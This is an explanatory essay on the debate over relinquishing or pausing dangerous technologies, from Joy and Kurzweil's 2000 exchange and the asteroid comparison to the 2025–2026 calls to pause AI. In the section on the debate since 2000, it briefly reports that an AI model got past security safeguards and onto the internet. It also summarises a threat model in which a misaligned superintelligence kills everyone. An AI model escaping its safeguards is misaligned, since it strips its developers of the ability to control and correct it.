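# Is restraining powerful technology itself an existential risk? Kurzweil's asteroid comparison and the debate over relinquishment

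## The question and the terms it needs

Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology, or the pursuit of the knowledge behind it, because the technology seems too dangerous. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a famous case for it in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He feared that emerging technologies would let a small group, or a single laboratory accident, wipe out the human species, and he thought the only realistic protection was not to develop the most dangerous ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied within months, in *Promise and Peril*, that abandoning whole fields of research would leave deadly expertise to the least responsible people. On this view, relinquishment would not keep us safe and might itself put us in danger.

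The nuclear bomb shows why this question is hard to settle by instinct. An all-out nuclear war might end civilisation for good, which is reason enough to want to get rid of the bomb. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if astronomers noticed a large asteroid in time, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting it. If a treaty had scrapped every warhead, and the engineers who knew how to build one had died without passing on their knowledge, nuclear war would be impossible, but so would this defence against the asteroid. Is it safe to give up a dangerous technology that might also save humanity from another danger?

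Kurzweil (2005) brought asteroids into the dispute over relinquishment when he remarked in passing, in *The Singularity Is Near*, that technology will protect humanity from them. In the long argument around this remark, people on both sides use the same few words in different senses.

### Existential risk, natural and man-made

Bostrom classifies risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). He calls a risk "existential" if it is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or severely limit for good what that life could become. An existential catastrophe is the event or lasting condition in which such a risk comes true.

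Bostrom's definition covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, not only humans. So if machines replaced humans and flourished, that would not obviously count as extinction for him. It would for Joy, since one of the outcomes he fears is robots replacing the human species.

Much of the debate over restraint depends on the idea of lost potential, which needs more explanation than extinction does. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he names two ways this could happen: an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation, and a failed world that people can never escape. Both must be permanent to count, and Bostrom applies this requirement strictly. On his view, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years or a global dark age would be horrible, but neither would be existential if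 humanity eventually recovered.

When Ord writes of the potential that humanity could lose, he has in mind the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth will stay habitable, and the far longer span open to a species that learned to live beyond it. Bostrom has in mind the chance of developing into something well past the present human condition. By his definition, a humanity that never built a technological civilisation would already have suffered an existential disaster, so without technology there is no chance of avoiding one. That conclusion gets its force partly from the definition. Someone who cares about extinction but not about unrealised potential can accept the reasoning and still be untroubled by the conclusion.

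Whether something counts as a "risk" here also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The explosion could not in fact have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people have to act on the best estimate they have. So whoever calls restraint an existential risk is claiming that, on present knowledge, it has some chance of ending in catastrophe. That claim can be true even if the chance is tiny and the technology's own risk is much larger.

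Natural existential risk comes from causes that humans did not create, and the standard example is a large asteroid impact. Man-made risk comes from human activity, such as all-out nuclear war. Some risks are partly both. A new disease may arise naturally, but Bostrom notes that travel, the food trade and city life have made it easier for one to reach much of the world's population. The distinction matters for relinquishment because giving up a technology can remove a man-made risk but cannot prevent an asteroid impact. Bostrom and Ord both think that most of the danger is now man-made, which is why people propose restraint.

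### Three kinds of restraint

Joy wrote about three technologies: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Kurzweil adopted the label, and under robotics he includes strong AI, meaning machine intelligence at the human level and beyond. Nanotechnology is the clearest example of what "giving up" a technology could mean.

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, imagined machines called assemblers that could build almost any product cheaply, including cures and solar cells. He also described a disaster in which a tiny machine builds copies of itself from whatever living matter it touches, spreads like pollen and reduces the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field call this "gray goo".

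Broad relinquishment would give up the whole field. Research on assemblers would stop, and so would nanoscale medicine and electronics, whether or not a given project could hurt anybody. (It is possible to go further still. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to renounce modern technology altogether, a position that both Joy and Kurzweil reject.)

Fine-grained relinquishment would give up only specific dangerous designs or practices. Kurzweil's example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, asking nanotechnologists not to develop physical things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He adds a second rule, against self-replicating machines that carry their own instructions for replication. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so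 a stray machine could not keep multiplying. A laboratory could follow both rules and still work on nearly everything Drexler hoped for.

A pause is a halt meant to last for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Bostrom considers a case in which a leading laboratory has just built the first general assembler and other laboratories are close behind. Dangerous replicators would be much easier to make than a reliable defence against them, and designs for the replicators may already be on the internet. He concludes that governments would have to keep the assembler from spreading until they had reliable countermeasures. They would not need to ban it, but they would have to limit its uses and monitor compliance closely. As a last resort, he would allow force against a country that refused to join. This is a pause because the limits can end once the defences work.

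"Broad" and "fine-grained" describe how much people give up, while "pause" describes for how long. The two can combine in any way, and speakers often leave one of them unstated. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was. They came closest to agreeing on a ban on the most powerful new models, perhaps those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, with smaller models still allowed. Such a ban is a pause because it is meant to be temporary, and it is close to fine-grained relinquishment because it covers only the most powerful models.

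The claim that restraint is an existential risk therefore means something different for each kind of restraint. For broad relinquishment, it means that humanity will someday need something only the abandoned field could have supplied, or that suppressing a whole field will do lasting damage. For fine-grained relinquishment, it means that the forbidden design was itself indispensable. That claim is much narrower, though not empty. Kurzweil argued in 2005 that a defence against rogue replicators would eventually have to replicate too, so he wanted an exception to the rule. For a pause, it means either that the delayed technology would have prevented a disaster that strikes in the meantime, or that the pause never ends.

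### Four routes from restraint to catastrophe

Writers on the subject describe four ways in which restraint could lead to an existential catastrophe.

1. Restraint may leave natural dangers unanswered. A civilisation that gives up rockets and nuclear explosives still has asteroids to worry about, and has fewer means of turning one aside.

2. Restraint may withhold defences against man-made dangers. Defensive technology (technology that mainly prevents, detects or limits harm) often grows out of the same research as the weapon, so if careful laboratories stop while reckless ones continue in secret, an attack could find everyone unprotected.

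3. Restraint may, if it is permanent, forfeit humanity's potential. People would live on, perhaps comfortably, in what writers call permanent stagnation, and would never reach the technological maturity that was open to them.

4. Restraint may need a lasting tyranny to enforce it. To stop a line of research everywhere and for good, a world government might have to watch every laboratory and make itself proof against revolt, and a government with those powers could close off humanity's future by itself.

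An asteroid or a secret weapon could arrive during a short halt, whereas stagnation and tyranny count as existential only if they last. The routes also differ in whether they require restraint to work. The argument about withheld defences depends on some people cheating, while the argument about forfeited potential depends on nobody cheating for long enough to matter. A ban cannot fail in both ways at once, although people might evade it in its first decades and be unable to afterwards.

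### The debate since 2000

Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a technology conference and received part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book. The manuscript described a future in which people gained near immortality by merging with machines. Joy thought it understated the dangers. His article appeared in *Wired* in April 2000.

Kurzweil's reply of October 2000 agrees with Joy that the dangers were real, a view Kurzweil often found himself defending against sceptics. He wrote that they differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how finely one could and should draw the line. He took Joy to be asking for a halt across broad fields such as nanotechnology. Joy's own wording was looser. He wanted to limit the development of "the technologies that are too dangerous", which could mean a whole field or a handful of designs. In 2005, in a book chapter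 on the promise and peril of GNR, Kurzweil reported a private message in which Joy said he had never intended broad relinquishment, so the two men may always have disagreed less than their reputations suggested.

The same argument is now taking place over AI, where the proposed restraint is usually called a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked in early 2023 for a six-month halt to advanced AI research. It later issued a statement on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The computer scientist Stuart Russell said this was not a ban, "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members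 would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with no fixed end date, until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. People would keep the safe AI applications they already have.

By the end of 2026, AI companies themselves were asking for some form of restraint. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. He also delayed the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build better ones. It also reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got past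 security safeguards and onto the internet. Some politicians want more. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who called in one sentence for both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, although the two demands differ in scope and duration.

The objections have carried over as well. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the case against a halt is that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread, and that no single regulator controls the race. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue for both restraint and continued development. In an essay of 30 November, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), they call for society to make deliberate choices about superintelligence. Altman asked the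 same day for limits on how far it may surpass people. But the essay also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and lists better defence against cyber threats among the benefits AI already brings.

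## The case for giving up dangerous technologies

Joy's case for relinquishment starts from a comparison with nuclear weapons. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to control than the bomb because they could produce things that copy themselves, and because making those things would require knowledge rather than rare materials.

### Self-replication and the small group

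Joy explained the point about copying in an interview with Casey Walker. A factory has to make a bomb and someone else has to set it off, whereas a flu virus spreads when people sneeze and makes more of itself in the body of each person who catches it. Joy feared that people would use genetic engineering to make things that spread this way, and nanotechnology to build small machines that could operate on their own in the physical world and copy themselves.

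Self-replication increases the damage a single act can do. An attacker would need about ten nuclear weapons to destroy ten cities, and each one takes more work, but would have to release a working replicator only once because it copies itself. An accidental release could do about as much damage as a deliberate one, so Joy worried about laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

To make a nuclear bomb, a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large installations that other governments have some chance of noticing. Joy expected his three technologies to need nothing so scarce. If he was right, governments could not limit who has these technologies by watching the materials, which is how they usually limit who has the bomb.

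Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would kill everybody if they could. In 2000, when the world had about six billion people, that would have been 600 people. Their wishes hardly matter while mass destruction takes the resources of a state, but if it takes only a good education and a laboratory bench, one of them is enough to cause it. In April 2000 the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* described Joy's fear similarly, as the extinction of the species through the acts of "a misguided few".

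### Why Joy wanted to limit knowledge

Governments can control uranium because it is scarce. If knowledge is a weapon's only scarce ingredient, it is the only one left to control. Joy therefore saw no realistic alternative to relinquishment, which he wanted to bring about "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Many readers rejected this. The Los Angeles Times reported that most industry leaders treated Joy like an ageing relative who had begun to behave oddly, and politely dismissed his idea as pessimism. A founder of the Extropy Institute, a group that hopes to use technology to go beyond human limits, was harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he described Joy as the latest in a centuries-old line of theocrats and autocrats who had attacked the search for knowledge.

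Neither response shows that Joy was wrong about the danger. But relinquishment is the only realistic option only if the alternatives fail, and the obvious alternative is defence. Joy's comparison with infection gives some reason to doubt that defence would work. The police can stop a bomb by finding the factory or the person carrying it, but once a replicator is loose, defenders have to find every copy, while the attacker only had to make the first. Bostrom had much the same worry about the first assembler. Defence may still be possible, but it has to come first, which is a better argument for delaying the technology than for giving it up for good.

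The other way to resist Joy's argument is to deny that relinquishment is realistic. The Los Angeles Times listed among the obvious objections that people could not slow technological progress even if they wanted to. Kurzweil argues that a broad ban would leave the dangerous work to the least responsible people. If either objection is right, relinquishment fails along with the other options, which Joy had already ruled out.

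Joy's proposal also leaves open how long the restraint should last. The Los Angeles Times interpreted it as a pause, long enough for people to think before they passed a point of no return. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, described the article as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work, which is a much weaker demand than a pause. By 2006 the emphasis had shifted to access. Huang (2006), who interviewed Joy for *New Scientist* in *How much do we need to know?*, summarized Joy's message as keeping dangerous information and technologies away from malign individuals.

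Limiting access is a weaker demand than limiting the pursuit of knowledge. A limit on access would let a laboratory find out what makes a virus deadly as long as it kept the method secret, while the 2000 wording might rule out the research altogether. The weaker rule would be easier for scientists to accept, but it offers no protection against an accident at the laboratory itself.

### McKibben and the idea of enough

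Three years after Joy's article, the environmentalist Bill McKibben criticized the same three technologies for a different reason in *Enough* (2003). He was known for *The End of Nature*, which argued that people were irrevocably altering the environment. In *Enough* he worried about human nature, and thought that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology each threatened to take people past a point of no return, into a future in which human life might lose its meaning.

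One of McKibben's chief targets is germline genetic engineering, which alters genes that children inherit. The Nation's *Germline Warfare* likens adopting it to crossing the Rubicon, and says McKibben shows readers what may lie on the other side and urges them to be content on this one. Publishers Weekly's *ENOUGH* calls the line he draws moral and spiritual. So McKibben's case for stopping doesn't depend on a disaster. He thinks people already have what they need for a good life and would lose more than they gained from further progress of this kind.

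McKibben also argues that the technologies threaten freedom, in a passage that Reason's *Enough Already* quotes in order to attack it. He says they would first take away parents' liberty, then strip freedom from every later generation, and finally destroy "forever the possibility of meaningful choice". For example, a parent whose neighbours all engineer their children might find it hard to refuse, and an engineered child would have to live with traits that somebody else had picked.

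McKibben and Joy are often on the same side, but their arguments are independent. If engineers proved that gene editing and nanomachines could never cause a catastrophe, Joy would lose his main reason to object. McKibben would still object, because a perfectly safe technology could produce lives that he thinks are empty. If McKibben became convinced that engineered people could live freely and meaningfully, his argument would fail, but Joy's would be unaffected because a plague could still kill those people.

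The difference also affects how long restraint should last. Joy's reason for restraint would no longer apply if somebody found a way to make the technology safe. McKibben's still would, because if people already have enough, they don't need even a safer version. McKibben is therefore much more open than Joy to the charge that restraint would forfeit humanity's potential. Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity stopped forever at its present condition, whereas for McKibben the irreversible loss would come from leaving that condition behind. Measuring risk won't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what is worth keeping.

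### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

The present-day case for relinquishment is mostly about AI. In *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), the historian Michael Bess argued that humankind should refrain from building superintelligent machines. Estimates of their arrival then still ranged from a few decades to a couple of centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much more urgent case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis.

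Joy worried about malicious people and careless laboratories, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even well-meaning people would fail. Researchers grow a modern AI through training rather than crafting it part by part, and they don't fully understand the result. In most fields people can manage without full understanding because they learn from their mistakes. But if the first superintelligence that goes wrong kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, the two conclude that people would have to cross the gap from human intelligence to superintelligence safely on the first try, and that today's scientists rely too much on trial and error to manage it.

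If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, many of the usual objections to a ban are irrelevant. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they answer the objection that AI offers great benefits by saying that nobody can use a superintelligence that kills everyone. The objection that a rival country will build superintelligence first fails for the same reason, since the rival would die too. These answers depend on the danger being close to certain. Someone who put it at one in ten might still support a ban, but would have to weigh its drawbacks, which Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need to do.

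In *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* gives the details, which they offer as a first draft and not as expert advice. They want to prevent superintelligence for decades. Because nobody knows how capable an AI can become before it is dangerous, they accept that this "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Companies would stop making new specialised AI chips, and inspectors would monitor the existing ones to make sure nobody used them to develop more capable systems. Publishing certain AI research or carrying out certain experiments would also become illegal.

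The limits on research are the part closest to Joy's proposal, and his comparison with the bomb helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want them. AI is currently more like a nuclear weapon than a flu virus, because a company needs more than 100,000 expensive chips to train a leading model. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, so governments can monitor a scarce resource, as they do with uranium. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a trained model is easy to copy and takes far less hardware to run than to train.

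In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people could ever train powerful AI on consumer hardware, governments would need much more intrusive measures, which would fail sooner. AI would then be the kind of technology Joy feared, one that a few people with the right knowledge could build in private. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather stop the research before that happens. They admit that no law can keep a scientist from thinking about algorithms at home, but guess that a ban on publishing new ones would deter 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies.

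They also say the ban "can be narrowly targeted", although they describe it as stopping AI research entirely. The two descriptions are compatible if the ban applies to research and not to products. People could still use ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and there would be exceptions for medical AI that was supervised and avoided dangerous generality. Efforts to make AI in general more capable would stop. This is broad relinquishment within AI, with exemptions for particular uses, and it seems narrow only when compared with giving up technology as a whole.

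### How their ban would end

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the ban could last forever. With enough time, researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI, or somebody would get around the rules. They would oppose a permanent ban even if it were possible, because they suspect that holding humanity at its present level indefinitely would take draconian control over what people think and do, and because they want our descendants to be free to explore the stars. Like the people who call restraint an existential risk, they value humanity's long-term potential.

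Their plan is to use the time to make people smarter. They hope biotechnology, including genetic engineering, will produce researchers so much more capable than today's that they could get superintelligence right at the first attempt. This would be slow even on hopeful assumptions, since a child born with engineered genes would need twenty years or more to become a researcher. They claim only that this is the best plan they can think of that might have a chance of working.

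This puts Yudkowsky and Soares directly at odds with McKibben. They would hold back AI until people became smart enough to build it safely, and the genetic engineering he most wants to prevent is a leading candidate for making people smarter. If governments adopted both proposals, the AI ban could fail after some decades, or governments could try to make it permanent, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't want. Supporters of relinquishment can block each other's plans, so it makes little sense to defend or attack relinquishment as a whole.

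### The prohibition statement of October 2025

A much larger group supports a shorter demand, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

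*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Its backers want companies to keep building controllable tools for particular problems in areas such as health and energy. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they do not say in the statement which chips or experiments a ban would cover. That probably helps explain how so many people could sign it, but it leaves governments with the hard part. If nobody knows how capable a system can become before it is dangerous, a government that wants to prevent superintelligence also has to decide how far below superintelligence to stop.

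People disagree about what to call the proposal. Stuart Russell, who signed it, declines to call it a ban and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter uses the word "moratorium".

Since the prohibition comes with conditions for lifting it, it is a pause, though one that might never end. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the signatories do not promise that anyone will lift the prohibition once both are met. They also name no body to judge whether scientists agree. If researchers solved the safety problem completely and the public still said no, superintelligence would stay forbidden. Some people will see that as democracy working properly, but anyone who thinks that humanity's potential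 depends on superintelligence will see a way for the present generation to give up that potential on behalf of every later one.

The signatories seem to differ on this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio talks about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he treats the prohibition as a step toward building it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. If he means that literally, proof of safety should not change his mind, and his position is closer to McKibben's than to Joy's.

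The institute published a poll of Americans along with the statement, and 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is good evidence that the demand is popular. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also claimed that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on a reported finding that only 5 per cent support today's unregulated development. But a person can reject unregulated development and still want the country to move quickly under some rules.

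### An answer to the asteroid objection

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss asteroids when they explain why their ban should end, but one can build a good answer for this side from what its members have written.

*Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* sets out Ord's argument that humans almost certainly could not have survived for more than 200,000 years if natural risk were as high as 1 per cent per century. A halt of a few decades would therefore expose humanity to very little extra natural danger. We can't infer from this record how dangerous engineered pathogens or superintelligence are, because our ancestors faced neither.

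Most technology would also continue under relinquishment. Joy proposed to limit only the technologies that are too dangerous, and telescopes and rockets can be built without self-copying nanomachines. McKibben's boundary, which concerns changes to human nature, leaves room for both as well. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that a society worried about losing progress to an AI ban should speed up somewhere else, for instance by building more nuclear power plants. They think governments already regulate medicine, housing and nuclear power far too heavily. They reject the idea that civilisation must either race ahead with AI or fade out on a single planet.

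This is a strong reply to anyone who means the asteroid literally and has a temporary ban in mind. It is much weaker if the ban is permanent, because a danger that is rare in any one century will eventually arrive. It also does less to address man-made dangers. As *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out, superintelligence might protect people from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, so a delay lowers the total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with other threats.

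The reply doesn't work for the nuclear bomb, because people would be giving up the device they might want to use against an asteroid, even if they kept all other technology.

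## Kurzweil's case against broad relinquishment, and what he says about asteroids

Kurzweil was worried about engineered diseases long before Joy wrote his article. In the mid-1980s, while writing *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he thought that people with the right training and fairly ordinary equipment could already create one by altering a microbe. He deliberately left this out of the book because he did not want to hear on the radio one day that the people behind a disaster had got the idea from him. This was a small act of relinquishment, but he thinks that giving up whole fields would make a disaster more likely. He argues this most fully in chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*.

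### The argument in five steps

Kurzweil makes the argument in pieces, in different parts of the chapter. Put together, they run as follows.

1. The benefits and dangers of GNR come from the same research, so people could not give up a whole field without giving up nearly all technical development.
2. Only a worldwide totalitarian government could make everyone do that.
3. Even then, some people would continue in secret, and they would tend to be the least responsible ones.
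4. Responsible researchers would lose the tools and knowledge they need to develop defences.
5. Broad relinquishment would therefore make a disaster more likely.

Nanotechnology is Kurzweil's main example of how benefits and dangers come together. Engineers in electronics, energy and medicine all keep making their devices smaller, by a factor of about four in each dimension every decade, and he thinks nanotechnology is where this leads. It is therefore not a single project that a government could cancel, and because each advance is harmless in itself, there is no obvious point at which to stop. He backs this up with a long quotation about how modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich society to pay for it, then reveals that Kaczynski wrote it. He agrees with Kaczynski that nobody can keep only the good parts of technology, but disagrees about whether they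 are worth the bad.

Kurzweil expects that nobody would accept broad relinquishment willingly, because a company or country that did so would be committing economic suicide. He therefore thinks only a totalitarian government could impose it.

A calculation in the chapter shows why Kurzweil puts so much weight on defences. Suppose somebody releases a nanobot (a robot on the scale of molecules) that turns living matter into copies of itself. He puts the carbon in all living things at about 10⁴⁵ atoms and the carbon in one nanobot at about 10⁶, so it would take about 10³⁹ nanobots to use it all up. The first nanobot would reach that number after only 130 doublings, which would take about three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. The result depends little on the starting figures, since with 100,000 times less carbon the nanobots would finish only half an hour sooner.

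In practice nanobots are too small to travel fast, so Kurzweil thinks the destruction would take weeks to spread around the world. But an attacker could avoid this delay by first spreading the nanobots so thinly that they used only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. The destruction would then take about 50 more doublings, or roughly 90 minutes. Nobody could invent a defence in that time, so one would have to exist already, and Kurzweil doubts that it would if the people best able to build it had obeyed a ban.

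Kurzweil made much of this case before the book. In an October 2000 essay, he argued that benefits and dangers are inseparable, using the same quotation from Kaczynski, and that a ban would drive research underground. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, a contribution to an online debate about a report by the US president's bioethics council, Kurzweil (2004) added that a ban would need a totalitarian government. He also claimed that the surest way to prevent defensive technologies would be to relinquish the pursuit of knowledge in broad areas.

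### Problems with the argument

Kurzweil's claim about the unity of technology is hard to reconcile with his claim about secret research. If advanced medicine needs a whole technological society behind it, then advanced weapons presumably do too. If a ban on nanotechnology really did require governments to close the chip factories and the makers of scientific instruments, a terrorist group that wanted to build a nanobot would have nothing to build it with. Kurzweil says that responsible researchers would lose access to the tools they need, but he doesn't explain why criminals would keep theirs.

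Kurzweil's case is stronger in genetics. By 2005, he says, a routine college laboratory could already create pathogens potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A ban then would have come too late to disarm attackers but would still have stopped work on vaccines. A ban on nanotechnology would not have had this problem, because nobody could yet build a self-replicating nanobot. His argument about defences therefore depends on how far a technology has already spread, so it doesn't apply equally to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

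Kurzweil argues that broad relinquishment would require a worldwide totalitarian government, but he also thinks such a government is unlikely, because decentralised communication helps democracy. He credits fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers with defeating the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. If both claims are right, broad relinquishment is also unlikely, and the remaining worry is a half-hearted attempt that law-abiding countries would observe and others would ignore.

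Even a half-hearted ban would reduce the number of people doing dangerous work, and so the number of accidents, which Joy feared as much as attacks. It would also leave the world less prepared for whatever the remaining people did. To show that the danger would increase overall, Kurzweil would have to show that the loss of preparation outweighs the drop in accidents and attacks. It may in some fields, but he doesn't compare the two or estimate either.

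### The asteroid passage

Kurzweil discusses asteroids in the part of the chapter that reviews the existential risks Bostrom and others have listed. He gives them a single paragraph, under the heading "Crashing the Party". Bostrom thinks that a species-destroying asteroid or comet, though extremely rare, was probably the only significant existential risk in human history before the mid-twentieth century.

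Kurzweil says that large impacts have happened repeatedly and threatened the existence of species alive at the time. He adds that this danger does not come from technology and that technology will protect us from it, "certainly within one to a couple of decades". Large impacts are rare, he says, and we don't see one coming. He finds it virtually certain that, by the time one threatens, our civilisation will "readily destroy the intruder before it destroys us".

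In the chapter, Kurzweil makes this point as a reason to stop worrying about asteroids. Just before it, he plays down two other dangers, that a particle accelerator might set off a chain reaction and that we might live in a simulation which somebody will switch off. After it, he plays down an attack by aliens, then concludes that GNR technologies are left as the primary concern.

Kurzweil doesn't mention relinquishment in his paragraph on asteroids. Some paragraphs earlier, while discussing the dangers of new technology, he says that relinquishment would make disaster more likely. The slogan "relinquish, and the asteroid gets you" joins the two statements through a natural inference that if technology will save us from asteroids, giving up technology would leave us with no defence. But his remark about asteroids is a forecast that a defence will arrive, and his remark about relinquishment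 is a claim about who would end up with dangerous knowledge. Neither implies that a ban on nanotechnology would leave anyone unable to deflect an asteroid.

Nor does he make the connection elsewhere in his main writings on relinquishment. His 2000 essay and his 2004 statement don't mention asteroids. They appear once more in chapter 8, near the beginning, and there he uses them to make almost the opposite point. Life on Earth, he says, has grown more complex at a smoothly accelerating rate in spite of large asteroids, just as human technology has in spite of major wars. (This would have been little comfort to the species that died out.)

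Kurzweil comes closest to saying that restraining technology is itself an existential risk when he discusses the possibility that we live in a simulation. He suggests that a civilisation running our universe to produce an explosion of knowledge might switch it off if no such explosion seemed to be coming. In that case, failing to progress would bring about the end. But this is about the most speculative idea in the chapter, and he says it isn't high on his list of worries.

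A post on the blog Afflictor comes closer to the asteroid slogan. Discussing an essay in which Kurzweil answered Stephen Hawking's warning about AI, the blogger agrees that AI may become an existential threat, but thinks that without it and other fast-growing technologies our species is "doomed sooner than later". This is the general idea behind the slogan, although the blogger doesn't name asteroids or any other cause of doom. Kurzweil makes a milder case in the essay itself, saying that technology has always been a double-edged sword and that people have strategies for keeping it safe.

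Kurzweil doesn't quite make the asteroid argument against relinquishment himself, but readers can build it from his material. It might still be a good argument, depending on what they take the asteroid to stand for.

### What the comparison could mean

The simplest interpretation is the literal one, that an asteroid is a real danger and a society that restrains technology would be less able to deal with it. This counts against a proposed restraint only if a large asteroid arrives while the restraint is in force and the restraint takes away the means of stopping it.

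Kurzweil himself gives reason to doubt the timing, since he says that such objects are rare and that none is in sight. It is also doubtful that stopping one would require strong AI or nanobots. Boslough (2016), writing about the impact that killed the dinosaurs, asks whether they could have defended their home with the science and technology we have, and whether they would have had the will or would have squabbled over who should pay. The technology he refers to already existed in 2016.

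Kurzweil could answer that a ban on nanotechnology would have to become a ban on everything, eventually including rockets. But a government that only froze technology at its present level could go on building rockets for centuries, unless it deliberately destroyed them or let the skills die out. Kurzweil's forecast implied that in 2005 the world still needed another decade or two of progress, and it has held up well enough that Ord, as quoted in *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, thinks no existential risk is better handled than that of asteroids and comets. Taken literally, then, the comparison has little to do with a ban on self-replicating machines.

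Kurzweil says that an asteroid impact is not a peril of technology. An asteroid would be on its way whether or not anybody had invented the telescope, and we can stop it only by building something to push it off course. Rogue nanobots, however, will exist only if people develop nanotechnology, and the people who develop a defence against them may make them easier to build. This difference is a problem for anyone who uses the asteroid as a model for dealing with man-made dangers such as engineered viruses and rogue nanobots.

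For the model to work, somebody must be going to build the weapon no matter what we do. The weapon would then be rather like an asteroid from the point of view of a country that obeys the ban, because the country's restraint would do nothing to stop it. Kurzweil's claim about underground research is meant to establish exactly this. It must also be possible to get the defence ready before the weapon, and the defence must not be too useful as a weapon itself. Even asteroid deflection may fail that last test. The title of *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* calls it "dual-use", meaning that people could use it to do harm as well as to prevent it. (SSSB stands for small solar system bodies, which are mostly asteroids and comets.)

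Alternatively, Kurzweil may be using the asteroid only to illustrate that doing nothing has risks too. This version is the easiest to defend because it needs just one danger that exists whatever we decide, and asteroids are certainly one. It is a good reply to anyone who assumes that stopping is automatically safe, but it doesn't help someone who already accepts that both choices are risky and wants to know which is worse.

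### Max More and the proactionary principle

Max More, the founder of the Extropy Institute who compared Joy to theocrats and autocrats, proposed a rule based on the idea that inaction has risks. His "proactionary principle" requires people to balance the risks of acting against the risks of not acting. It would replace the precautionary principle, which Kurzweil describes as the rule that it is better not to act if nobody knows the consequences of an action but some scientists think there is even a small risk that they would be profoundly negative.

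Kurzweil's example of Golden Rice shows the difference. Scientists engineered this rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Half a million children go blind each year from lack of the vitamin, and Kurzweil says activists delayed the rice by at least five years. A regulator following the precautionary principle could forbid the rice because it might have unknown effects, without having to consider the blindness that a delay would cause, while More's principle would require the regulator to count that harm.

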